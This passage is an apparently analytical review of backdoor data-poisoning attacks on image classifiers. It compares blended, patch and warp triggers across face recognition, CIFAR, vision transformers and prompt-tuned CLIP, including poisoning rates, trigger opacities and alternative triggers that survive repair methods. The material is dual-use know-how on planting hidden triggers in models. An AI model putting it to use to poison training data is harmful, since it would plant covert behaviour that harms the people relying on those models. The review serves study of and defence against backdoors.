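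Their image experiments are less direct. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 increased the success rate from 87% to 99%. They also compared four attacks and found that WaNet, Adaptive Blend and a related patch attack changed the low-variance dimensions more, relative to their normal spread, than BadNets did. They did not include the plain blended attack.

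The theory treats the trigger as a fixed shift, which closely approximates a blend at an opacity of 0.05, but its bound is too loose for small images. With the noise from the detector example, a quarter of the trigger's length is 0.8 standard deviations in a 32×32 image. If the data were Gaussian, over 40% of clean images would lie further than that from the mean. In a 224×224 image, a quarter of the length is 5.6 standard deviations, and the overlap almost disappears.

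The poisoning rate causes a more serious problem. With 115 poisoned faces among 600,000, the factor $1/\rho$ is about 5,000, so even a tiny ordinary error makes the bound useless. The results on sufficient trigger length assume a fixed poisoning rate as the dataset grows, and Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack succeeds if the rate shrinks toward zero. An attacker who can add only a few dozen images to a huge dataset is close to that unsolved case.

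The theory also seems to predict that noise is easier to learn than the cartoon. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so photographs vary little in fine detail, where much of the strength of noise lies. Photographs vary a lot in large shapes, which are the main component of cartoons. If DeepID nevertheless learned the cartoon more easily, the reason is probably in $r^{\text{poi}}$, the error of a particular network trained on limited data, which the theory does little to explain.

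### Trigger directions in a vision transformer

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) looked for the trigger inside trained networks, using backdoored models from BackdoorBench's collection. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers update the tokens and pass information between them. An extra token, [CLS], gathers information from the whole image, and the model uses it to classify the image.

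To find the trigger's effect at layer $l$, they ran each image through the model with and without the trigger and averaged the difference:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(x_{t,j}^{\,l} - x_j^{\,l}\big)$$

where $x_j^{\,l}$ is the layer's activations for clean image $j$, $x_{t,j}^{\,l}$ the activations for its triggered version, and $N$ the number of pairs. If this average is what drives the backdoor, adding it to a clean image's activations should produce the target label, and subtracting it from a triggered image's should restore the original one. Over 33 models with several kinds of trigger, adding the direction to all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images.

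They then removed the direction from the weights, so that no layer could write along it. The average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one exception was the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, whose success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% with 5% of the training data poisoned. Removal worked for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, so a single direction describes that backdoor well in some models but incompletely in others.

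The layer-by-layer results suggest how the model assembles the blended trigger. Adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to the [CLS] token alone had little effect until later layers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that each patch contains a different part of the fixed Hello Kitty picture, so the model needs a different feature in each place, and only later layers combine these features into one signal. Triggers such as WaNet's, which the model can detect in each patch separately, reached the [CLS] token earlier. The process proposed for the blended trigger resembles the idealised detector, which also adds up position-specific evidence, although the experiments do not show which features the individual patches use. This process may also explain why removing one direction was not enough on CIFAR-100.

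The method requires the trigger, so it is a way to study backdoors, not a defence against them. Finding poisoned images from the classifier's internal activations is a separate problem.

### Other patterns that activate the same backdoor

If a backdoor amounts to a direction inside the network, other changes to the image might move the activations the same way. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such *alternative triggers* in two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Their blended attack used Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.2. They estimated the backdoor direction $d$ from the average difference between triggered and clean features near the end of the network, and then adjusted the pixels of a clean image step by step to increase

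$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y_t\big) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle$$

The first term rewards a confident prediction of the target label $y_t$ (CE is the cross-entropy loss). The second term, weighted by $\beta$, rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie along the backdoor direction. A fixed limit on the change to each pixel keeps the result close to the original image.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the original blended trigger succeeded on 84.0% of images. Alternative triggers succeeded on 99.5% while changing pixels by up to 32 brightness levels, compared with up to 51 for the original Hello Kitty blend. Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, reduced the original trigger's success to below 10%, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Alternative triggers computed for the repaired models still succeeded on 87.5% of images after BAN and 79.1% after NAD.

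Whether these alternative triggers use the backdoor is less certain. Small, carefully computed changes can mislead most image classifiers, including clean ones, and Abad and colleagues report no similar targeted attack on clean models for comparison. They applied the original triggers to clean models and got chance results, but this only confirms that a model does not respond to the Hello Kitty pattern without having learned it. The second term of $J$ is designed to push features along the backdoor direction, so finding them there is weak evidence that the triggers use the backdoor. According to the abstract, the paper proves that alternative triggers must exist, but the argument it gives is geometric: many inputs lead to similar features, so several of them should produce the same shift.

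A simpler experiment in the same paper gives a partial control. Abad and colleagues also ran a standard targeted attack, which pushes the prediction towards the target label and ignores the backdoor direction. These are its success rates, in percent, on ResNet-18 models with four different backdoors, with changes of at most eight levels per pixel:

| Backdoor in the model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
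|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.2 | 75.2 | 34.5 |
| Blended | 97.0 | 72.9 | 91.5 |
| WaNet | 99.1 | 83.1 | 50.6 |
| Input-Aware (a different trigger for each image) | 22.3 | 7.1 | 10.7 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the blended model is by far the easiest to push into the target class. Ordinary weakness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the type of backdoor should then make little difference. A backdoor that responds to faint changes across the whole image may well respond to other faint changes of that kind. But on the two CIFAR datasets, the blended model is no easier to attack than the BadNets or WaNet models, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

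An attack that alters images to cause any misclassification often fails to find the backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, the target label was among the least common results of such an attack. Karayalçin and colleagues found the same for the blended trigger on CIFAR-100, where only 0.2% of altered clean images were classified as the target class. On CIFAR-10, however, about a fifth were.

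Alternative triggers also make a backdoor less like a password. In the 2017 tests, other patterns of the same kind never worked, but nobody had optimised them against the model. Someone with access to the weights may be able to compute a change to an image that works without seeing the Hello Kitty pattern. But Abad and colleagues' changes differ for every image, so an outsider could not reuse one as a replacement password.

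Reusable replacements do exist for patch triggers. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made a poisoned classifier more resistant to small perturbations, then computed the larger changes that still misled it. These changes produced conspicuous patches of colour in the images, often in the colours of the original trigger. A person could cut out such a patch, or make a new one in the same colour, and use it on other images with high success. The procedure did not break clean classifiers. Sun and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to blended triggers, which have no local patch to cut out. Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single alternative pattern that works on many images to future work.

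## Success rates at different opacities

In their 2017 face-recognition experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images, the trigger's opacity in those images, and its opacity in the images they showed to the trained model. Success rates ranged from under 2% to 100%, so a single success rate for the blended attack means little without these settings. A 2025 study trained models over a wider range of opacities and found that a backdoor learned from a faint trigger usually responds to a stronger one, but one learned from a strong trigger often doesn't respond to a fainter one.

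### The 2017 face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues used roughly 600,000 YouTube face images of 1,283 people. Their main target was DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network, which they trained from scratch on images shrunk to 47×55 pixels. They trained it for 450 epochs (rounds of training) and kept the version that did best on the test set. Without poisoning, it recognised 97.83% of the test faces.

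They gave all the poisoned faces one randomly chosen name. After training, they blended the trigger into every face in the clean dataset and counted how many the model identified by that name. Answers below the 0.85 confidence threshold did not count, so even where the success rate is low, the model may have ranked the target name first for many faces, but with too little confidence.

The table gives all their results for whole-image blending on DeepID, in percent. They did not test Hello Kitty at 0.5.

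| Pattern | Training opacity | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | ASR at test opacity 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 230 | 97.19 | 48.03 | 91.79 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13 | 92.96 | 99.89 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 | – |
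| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 230 | 97.62 | 58.67 | 95.70 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 97.61 | 83.69 | 99.61 | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 1,154 | 97.22 | 94.19 | 99.99 | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 230 | 97.59 | 8.69 | 53.77 | 96.74 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 577 | 97.49 | 27.96 | 85.92 | 99.87 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
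| Noise | 0.2 | 230 | 97.90 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With everything else fixed, the success rate always rose with more poisoned images and with a higher test opacity. The test opacity often made the larger difference. With 115 training images blended with noise at an opacity of 0.2, the same model's success rate rose from 1.83% at a test opacity of 0.1 to 97.43% at 0.5. This is the only setting in which 115 poisoned images gave a success rate above 90%, and at that test opacity the triggered images were half noise.

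A higher training opacity sometimes lowered the success rate. With 577 poisoned images and a test opacity of 0.1, the noise trigger succeeded on 28% of faces when the training opacity was 0.1, but on only 7% when it was 0.2. Training with the stronger trigger had made the model less sensitive to a weak one. At a test opacity of 0.5, however, the stronger training trigger did at least as well with every number of poisoned images.

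With the Hello Kitty pattern at a test opacity of 0.2, raising the training opacity from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the success rate from 83% to 75% with 115 images but raised it from 92% to 96% with 230. Chen and colleagues give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The faintest triggers reduced clean accuracy the most. With 1,154 poisoned images, accuracy for the Hello Kitty trigger was 95.59% at an opacity of 0.02 and 97.22% at 0.05. For the noise trigger, it was 96.91% at 0.1 and 97.72% at 0.2. The largest loss amounts to roughly 290 test images, but the test set has only ten images of each person. The model must therefore have given many people other than the target the wrong name or too low a probability. A trigger that changes each pixel by at most five levels may be hard to distinguish from ordinary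 variation in photographs, so a network that learns to react to it may also react to some clean faces.

In the tests with wrong triggers, Chen and colleagues dropped the confidence threshold, and the success rate was still 0% for every model. A clean model would rarely pick any particular one of the 1,283 names by accident, so a rate near 0% would be expected if the wrong patterns had no effect. The test shows that an arbitrary overlay does not activate the backdoor, but it provides little evidence about altered copies of the right trigger.

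### What 115 images amount to

The smallest poisoned set, 115 images, is only about 0.02% of the dataset, but all of it carries one name. If the target has 468 clean images, the average for the collection, the poisoned share of the target's images is

$$\frac{115}{468 + 115} \approx 0.20$$

or about a fifth. With 1,154 poisoned images, the share is 71%.

An inspector who draws ten images at random from the whole dataset has about a 0.2% chance of including a poisoned one. Drawing the ten from the target's images raises the chance to 89%, but the inspector would still have to know which of the 1,283 names to check and recognise a poisoned image on seeing it.

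The estimate of a fifth assumes that the target has an average number of images and that all 600,000 are in the training set. But Chen and colleagues set some aside for testing and for making poisoned images, which leaves fewer clean ones per person. They also describe the number of images per person as highly skewed. If a few people have a great many images, most people have fewer than the average. For someone with only 100 clean images, 115 poisoned ones would be 53% of the total.

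Their sampling procedure adds another uncertainty. To even out the skew, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every epoch, 115,470 in all, but they do not specify how they included the poisoned images. If they drew the target's 90 from the clean and poisoned images together, about 18 of them were poisoned. However, the numbers of poisoned images in the experiment, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154, are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down, which suggests that they may have measured the amount of poison against a single epoch. If they showed the network all 115 poisoned images in every epoch, along with 90 clean ones, 56% of the target's images were poisoned. A fifth is therefore a reasonable rough figure for the stored dataset, but the network may have seen a considerably higher share.

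### The glasses and the figure of 50 images

The abstract of the 2017 paper reports a success rate above 90% with "only around 50 poisoning samples". That result comes from the glasses trigger, for which Chen and colleagues used 57 poisoned images. For whole-image blends on DeepID, the smallest number they tried was 115, and the success rate with that many Hello Kitty blends never exceeded 83%.

Medium-sized purple sunglasses, translucent in training and opaque in testing, gave a success rate above 90% with 57 poisoned images. Large black-framed glasses reached only 7.25% with 57 images, and medium ones only 22.13% with 115. With 577 images, every pair tested passed 90%.

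When the glasses were opaque in training as well, 57 images were enough for a success rate of about 90% with either pair in the medium size. With black frames that were translucent in training, twice as many images produced only about a quarter of that success rate. Making the purple sunglasses translucent reduced their success rate little or not at all. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98% with both constructions, and wrong pairs of glasses never produced the target name.

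Results varied more in the camera test with five friends. With real sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of them after 40 poisoned images, 20 of which were real photographs, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. With reading glasses, it reached at least 20% for each person after 80 poisoned images. Each person had only five test photographs per type of glasses, so 20% means the attack worked on one photograph. The test shows that a real pair of glasses can trigger the backdoor, but it is too small to give a reliable success rate.

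### A network trained on clean faces first

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face to see whether clean data would protect the victim. Its frozen layers had learned from 2.6 million images of 2,622 celebrities. The pairs of opacities match some of the DeepID runs, which allows a direct comparison of the two networks:

| Trigger | Opacity in training / testing | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
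| Hello Kitty | 0.05 / 0.2 | 95.70% with 230 images | 92.70% with 1,154 images |
| Noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | 97.43% with 115 images | 99.86% with 11 images |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 0.2 / 1 | above 90% with 57 images | 85.44% with 577, 95.12% with 1,154 |

With the pretrained network, the attack needed about five times as many poisoned images when the pattern was Hello Kitty, but only a tenth as many when it was noise. Eleven images are about 0.002% of the dataset and 2% of an average person's images. Freezing the earlier layers is therefore an unreliable defence, because the victim does not know which pattern the attacker will choose.

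The frozen layers discussed in the previous section may not be the only reason for this reversal. VGG-Face takes images of 224×224 pixels, almost twenty times as many as DeepID's images have. If Chen and colleagues blended in the noise before they shrank the images, the shrinking would have averaged much of it away for DeepID and less for VGG-Face. A cartoon survives shrinking better, so the larger input would help it less.

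### Every combination of training and test opacity

The 2017 experiment tried two training opacities for each pattern, and the two patterns had none in common. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of opacities in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. They studied seven attacks, changing one measure of the trigger's strength at a time. For Blended, they trained a separate model at each of nine opacities from 0.01 to 0.3, then tested every model at all nine. They did this for the Hello Kitty and noise patterns on four datasets, which produced 72 models and 648 success rates.

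Lin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs, MNIST and CelebA. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which they divided into eight classes according to whether the person is smiling, has a slightly open mouth and wears heavy makeup. They used a ResNet-18 for every dataset except MNIST, where they used a smaller network. They poisoned 5% of the training images, or 10% for CelebA.

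These are the CIFAR-10 success rates, in percent, for about half of the opacities:

| Pattern | Training opacity | Test 0.05 | Test 0.1 | Test 0.15 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.01 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 37.9 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 46.1 | 82.2 | 91.8 | 94.1 | 88.5 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.1 | 20.9 | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Hello Kitty | 0.2 | 11.0 | 21.1 | 84.6 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
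| Hello Kitty | 0.3 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 56.2 | 99.9 |
| Noise | 0.01 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 16.7 | 88.3 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 98.1 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Noise | 0.3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 15.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |

A success rate near 10% on CIFAR-10 means the attack failed. Lin and colleagues probably included images of the target class in the test, and these make up a tenth of the dataset. On CelebA, where the classes are unequal in size, a failed attack scores about 29%.

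If the trigger was too faint in training, the model hardly learned it, and raising the opacity at test time helped only a little. The success rate for a noise trigger trained at an opacity of 0.05 never passed 20%. Once the model had learned the trigger, opacities above the training value worked at least as well as the training value, while much lower ones failed. A model trained on the Hello Kitty trigger at 0.1 recognised it almost perfectly at 0.3, but one trained at 0.3 did no better than chance at 0.1.

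For a fixed test opacity, the success rate rises and then falls as the training opacity increases. At a test opacity of 0.1, the Hello Kitty trigger's success rate peaked at 94.1% with a training opacity of 0.07, then fell to 55.5% at 0.15 and 21.1% at 0.2. The same effect probably explains the odd 2017 results for noise triggers, where training with the stronger trigger gave a lower success rate at a test opacity of 0.1.

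Lin and colleagues also found that fainter training triggers tended to reduce clean accuracy more, as in the 2017 table. The drop stayed below two percentage points on all four datasets.

### How faint a trigger each dataset allows

The grid also shows how faint a trigger a network can learn on each dataset. The last two columns of this table give the lowest training opacity from which the success rate passed 90% at one or more test opacities:

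| Dataset | Image size | Hello Kitty | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, greyscale | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| German traffic signs | 32×32, colour | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| CelebA | 128×128, colour | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The cartoon worked at a lower training opacity than the noise on all four datasets. This supports the 2017 finding for networks trained from scratch, and here both patterns were tested at the same opacities. However, two patterns at the same opacity can change an image by different amounts. At opacity α, a white area of a cartoon changes a pixel value of 120 by 135α levels, while uniform noise changes it by 64α on average. A cartoon with a large white background could therefore be about twice as strong as noise at the same opacity, a difference as large as the gap on CIFAR-10. The cartoon's smoothness may also help, but these results do not separate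 the two explanations.

CelebA allowed the faintest triggers. With a training opacity of 0.01, which changes no pixel by more than 2.55 levels, Hello Kitty succeeded on 99.4% of images at a test opacity of 0.1. The idealised detector in the previous section gives one reason to expect this. Its signal grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, and a CelebA image has 16 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same signal needs only a quarter of the opacity. The measured thresholds are close to that, at a fifth of the CIFAR-10 value for Hello Kitty and about a third for noise. The agreement may be partly luck, because the CelebA training set also held more poisoned images, over 16,000 against 2,500 for CIFAR-10.

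MNIST allows a fainter trigger than CIFAR-10 even though its images are the smallest, so image size cannot explain the difference. According to the statistical theory of Wang and colleagues, a trigger can be very faint if it changes images in a way that clean images do not vary. MNIST digits sit on a plain black background that hardly varies from image to image, so a faint tint on that background meets this condition.

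The type of image may also explain an apparent conflict with the 2017 results. DeepID learned Hello Kitty at 0.02 from 115 faces, while a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 failed to learn it properly at 0.03 from 2,500 images, with a success rate of at most 56%. The YouTube faces are cropped and aligned, so they vary less than pictures of trucks, cats and ships, and a faint overlay stands out more. DeepID's images also have two and a half times as many pixels. The poisoned share of the target class was probably not the reason, since it was higher on CIFAR-10, at about a third, than the estimate of a fifth for the faces.

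### Why faint training triggers carry over to stronger ones

The training data contains images with no trigger and images with the trigger at one opacity. The network learns to separate these two groups, but it has no examples of the opacities in between. In the simplest case, it computes a score that rises in proportion to the trigger's opacity and gives the target label when the score passes a cutoff. Training puts the cutoff somewhere between the score for no trigger and the score for the training opacity. A trigger stronger than the one used in training therefore scores above the cutoff, while a weaker one may fall below it.

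Interpolating between the CIFAR-10 results at neighbouring test opacities gives an estimate of the cutoff, taken here as the opacity where the success rate passes 55%, halfway between chance and complete success. For Hello Kitty, the cutoff is about 0.07 when the training opacity is 0.1, 0.13 when it is 0.2, and 0.20 when it is 0.3. For the noise pattern, the cutoffs are about 0.07, 0.13 and 0.18 at the same training opacities. Across both patterns and all training opacities from 0.1 to 0.3, the cutoff lies between 61% and 72% of the training opacity. As a rule of thumb, the backdoor in these models starts to work at about two thirds of its training opacity.

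With few poisoned images, the attacker has to use a test opacity well above the training opacity. In the 2017 experiment, 115 images poisoned with noise at an opacity of 0.1 gave a success rate of only 38% at a test opacity of 0.2. The requirement of 0.85 probability probably also raised the opacity needed. More poisoned images lowered it, and with 1,154 the success rate was 45% at the training opacity.

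Raising the trigger's opacity also reduces the photograph's contrast, which leaves less evidence for the correct class. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found such high success rates for noise at an opacity of 0.5.

Raising the test opacity can also lower the success rate. For the CIFAR-10 model trained with the Hello Kitty trigger at an opacity of 0.05, success fell from 94.1% at a test opacity of 0.2 to 88.5% at 0.3. For the traffic-sign model, trained at an opacity of 0.03, it fell from 83% to 67% over the same range. Both models had learned the trigger from very faint examples, and a much more visible cartoon may have pushed some images towards other classes. Chen and colleagues had concluded that success always increases with test opacity, which was true in their own measurements but is not true in general.

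Looking for an explanation, Lin and colleagues identified the neurons that carried the backdoor and measured how strongly they reacted to triggers of different opacities. The neurons' activity differed more clearly from their activity on clean images when the test trigger was stronger. The same weak test trigger produced a less distinct reaction in a model that had learned a stronger trigger. These results fit the idea of a score with a cutoff, but they come from a BadNets patch, not a blended trigger.

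Wu and colleagues kept Blended's opacity fixed in their main benchmark runs but varied it in an additional analysis. With 5% of the data poisoned, stronger test triggers were more likely to work once the blend ratio exceeded about 0.05. A very strong training trigger could keep weaker triggers from activating the backdoor neurons. Models also responded to a wider range of trigger strengths when the poisoning rate was higher, which agrees with the effect of adding poisoned faces in the 2017 experiments.

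Backdoors generalise less easily to changes in a trigger's other properties than to changes in its opacity. When Lin and colleagues trained CelebA models on a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide and tested them with the same picture at 24 pixels, success fell from 99.8% to 34%, close to chance. Raising the opacity strengthens the same change to each pixel, whereas enlarging the picture moves its details to other pixels. Results from faces poisoned with one size of glasses may therefore be a poor guide to results with another size. *Lilith* (2026), a paper on triggers that differ between training and use, says the conditions for such generalisation are still not understood well enough.

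Lin and colleagues found a similar effect of opacity with physical triggers. They photographed objects through translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities and tested the pictures on models trained with a digital trigger. The attack could succeed when the sheet was more opaque than the trigger used in training, but failed when it was less opaque. Success rates were generally lower than with digital triggers.

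Lin and colleagues advanced earlier work in 2025 by testing a full grid of training and testing trigger strengths. They call their work the first systematic study of mismatched trigger strength and say earlier researchers used the same trigger in training and testing. However, the 2017 experiment had already used different opacities for the two, and Shokri Kalisa (2023) had questioned the need for equal strength in a Delft thesis on federated learning, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data.

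The best-known numbers from the 2025 paper come from a white square patch on CIFAR-10, not from blended triggers. Lin and colleagues mixed two patch opacities in the poisoned images so that the backdoor would respond to both weak and strong patches. With a single training opacity, the lowest success rate at any test opacity was 10.61%, about chance. According to the abstract, mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 raised this to 92.77%. In the results table, however, 92.77% is the figure for a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1, and the figure for 1.0 and 0.1 is only 66.98%. The abstract's figures on evading a defence also come from the square patch.

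## Success rates on standard image classifiers

A blended trigger at the usual benchmark opacity of about 0.2 works almost every time if 5% of the training images carry it. Tajalli and colleagues (October 2026) measured success rates between 98.9% and 99.8% on four datasets. When they poisoned only 0.3% of the images, the rates ranged from 73.5% to 94.8%.

### Four datasets and two poisoning rates

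Tajalli and colleagues trained each ResNet18 from scratch for 200 epochs, with the first class of each dataset as the target label. The table compares Blend with BadNets and WaNet. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Blend | BadNets | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 99.8 (94.3) | 100 (94.5) | 98.5 (93.4) |
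| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% (WaNet 2%) | 94.8 (94.8) | 100 (94.7) | 95.3 (93.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 99.7 (72.4) | 100 (72.9) | 99.8 (66.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3% | 88.6 (73.6) | 99.8 (73.5) | 91.7 (66.6) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 99.38 (58.24) | 99.97 (58.37) | 99.93 (57.88) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 84.22 (58.74) | 94.04 (59.12) | 87.94 (58.64) |
| Imagenette | 5% | 98.9 (88.6) | 100 (88.3) | 97.2 (86.6) |
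| Imagenette | 0.3% | 73.5 (88.6) | 86.7 (88.1) | 61.0 (79.1) |

A poisoning rate of 5% can leave the target class with more poisoned images than genuine ones, because all the poisoned images carry the same label. Each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the dataset, so the target class has about five poisoned images for every genuine one. In Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio is ten to one. Anyone who looked through the target class would see that most of the pictures show something else. The near-perfect success rates therefore show that a network can learn the trigger, but not that an attacker could plausibly add this many images to a dataset unnoticed.

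The 0.3% rows are closer to a realistic attack, at least for the datasets with ten classes. In CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 images, or about 3% of the pictures labelled with the target class. But that share is still 23% in CIFAR-100 and over a third in Tiny ImageNet.

With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, Blend's success rate was 5 to 13 percentage points lower than that of BadNets on every dataset. All three attacks did worst on Imagenette, probably because its current version has only about 9,500 training images, which gave the networks about 28 poisoned examples to learn from. Tajalli and colleagues shrank these images to 80×80 pixels, but they still had six times as many pixel values as a CIFAR image. A larger image contains more evidence of a faint pattern, but the shortage of examples seems to have mattered more.

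WaNet did slightly better than Blend on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet at 0.3%, but only the WaNet attacker controls the training process. WaNet can also reduce clean accuracy more. Compared with a model with no backdoor, it reduced clean accuracy by almost seven points on CIFAR-100 and almost nine on Imagenette at 0.3%, while Blend never reduced it by as much as one point.

Adaptive Blend, which leaves out part of the pattern in each poisoned image, was less reliable than plain Blend. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 53.9% of images when 5% of the training images were poisoned, and on 87.9% when only 0.3% were. On Imagenette, the higher poisoning rate worked better, with 94.9% success at 5% and 54.4% at 0.3%. The attack deliberately weakens the link between the trigger and the target label to make poisoned images harder to find inside the network, which may be why poisoning more images doesn't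 always help.

The table's figures come from one training run each. To see how much they depend on chance, Tajalli and colleagues reran four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. At 5% poisoning, Blend's success rate varied by less than half a point across seeds, and changing the target class moved it by less than one point. WaNet's success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across seeds, so the 98.5% in the table is near the top of its range. They did not repeat these tests at 0.3% poisoning, where success rates may vary more because there are far fewer poisoned examples.

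### Other network architectures

A backdoor that depended on the details of one network would be of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which network the victim will train. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated most of the attacks on two other architectures: VGG16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-Small, a vision transformer. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, with 5% of the training images poisoned:

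| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.66 | 98.96 |
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive Blend | 53.9 | 64.58 | 83.51 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 99.40 | 22.12 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.52 | 3.47 |

Blend left clean accuracy almost unchanged on the other two networks. VGG16 scored 93.43% with the backdoor and 93.50% without it, while ViT-Small scored 81.10% with the backdoor and 80.62% without it.

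One likely reason for Blend's stability is that its pattern always has the same values in the same places. A vision transformer's first step multiplies each patch's pixel values by learned weights, and this can already measure how well the patch matches its part of the Hello Kitty picture. A convolutional network can detect the pattern in another way, for instance from the cartoon's outlines. Both can do this with the same computations they use for ordinary images.

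WaNet shifts pixels slightly instead of adding a fixed pattern, so the change depends on the photograph. A patch of plain sky, for example, looks the same before and after. In its usual form, the attack also trains the network on images with other, random warps and their correct labels, so the network has to distinguish one particular warp from similar ones. Like WaNet, BppAttack changes each photograph differently and failed on the transformer.

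BadNets' patch of a few pixels worked on all three networks, which suggests that a fixed pattern may be enough for stability and that Blend's doesn't come from covering the whole image. But these are single runs, and WaNet's success rate varied widely between seeds even on ResNet18, so part of its drop on the transformer could be due to an unlucky seed. The transformer was also a weak classifier, with clean accuracy about 14 points below ResNet18's. A transformer pretrained on a larger image dataset might learn WaNet's warp more easily.

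### A prompt-tuned CLIP model

Many organisations now adapt a large existing model instead of training a classifier from scratch. CLIP, a common choice, has one network for images and one for text, both trained on captioned pictures. It turns an image and a description of each class into lists of numbers, then picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's. In *prompt tuning*, the trainer leaves both networks unchanged and trains only a small extra network that adjusts the class descriptions to each image.

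In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested whether this small network is enough to hold a backdoor. They tuned CLIP on ten datasets, including satellite images and photographs of food, pets and aircraft, and poisoned 10% of the tuning images. For each dataset, they tuned the model on some classes and kept the others for testing. They added the target label to the unseen classes so they could measure the attack there too.

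The blended trigger succeeded on an average of 99.73% of images from the seen classes and 97.65% from the unseen ones. Its lowest rates were 98.91% on seen classes, in a dataset of textures, and 92.47% on unseen classes, in the pet photographs. WaNet averaged 92.52% on seen classes and 81.64% on unseen ones, and only 44.36% on the unseen classes of satellite images. The blended trigger's high success rate resembles the 2017 result for noise on VGG-Face and may have the same cause, which is that an obvious pattern shifts a frozen network's output in a consistent way.

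The backdoored models averaged 81.68% accuracy on the classes they were tuned on, compared with 82.19% for clean models. On unseen classes, average accuracy fell from 70.29% to 67.08%. The largest drop, from 73.62% to 65.57%, was on a dataset of human actions. A customer who tested the model only on the classes used for tuning would miss most of this loss. Some of this loss may be variation between training runs, since each dataset had only one clean model.

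Jindal and colleagues note that the blended trigger is perceptible because it changes some pixels by at least 40 of 255 brightness levels. A blend changes no pixel by more than $255\alpha$ levels, so the opacity $\alpha$ must have been at least 0.157. BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its pattern together with the small network, achieved averages of 99.04% and 96.70% while changing no pixel by more than four levels. High success on CLIP therefore doesn't require a visible trigger. But BadCLIP's attacker runs the tuning process, while a blended attacker can use any picture as the trigger without knowing the model.

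Jindal and colleagues also retrained CLIP's whole image network with three different blended patterns. Gaussian noise succeeded on 99.7% of images, written text on 94.7% and a triangle on 86.1%. Noise was also easier to learn than the cartoon for VGG-Face, but the reverse was true for networks trained from scratch. The three patterns may also differ in how much they change the image, so their shape is not the only possible explanation for the different success rates.

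### What earlier benchmarks found

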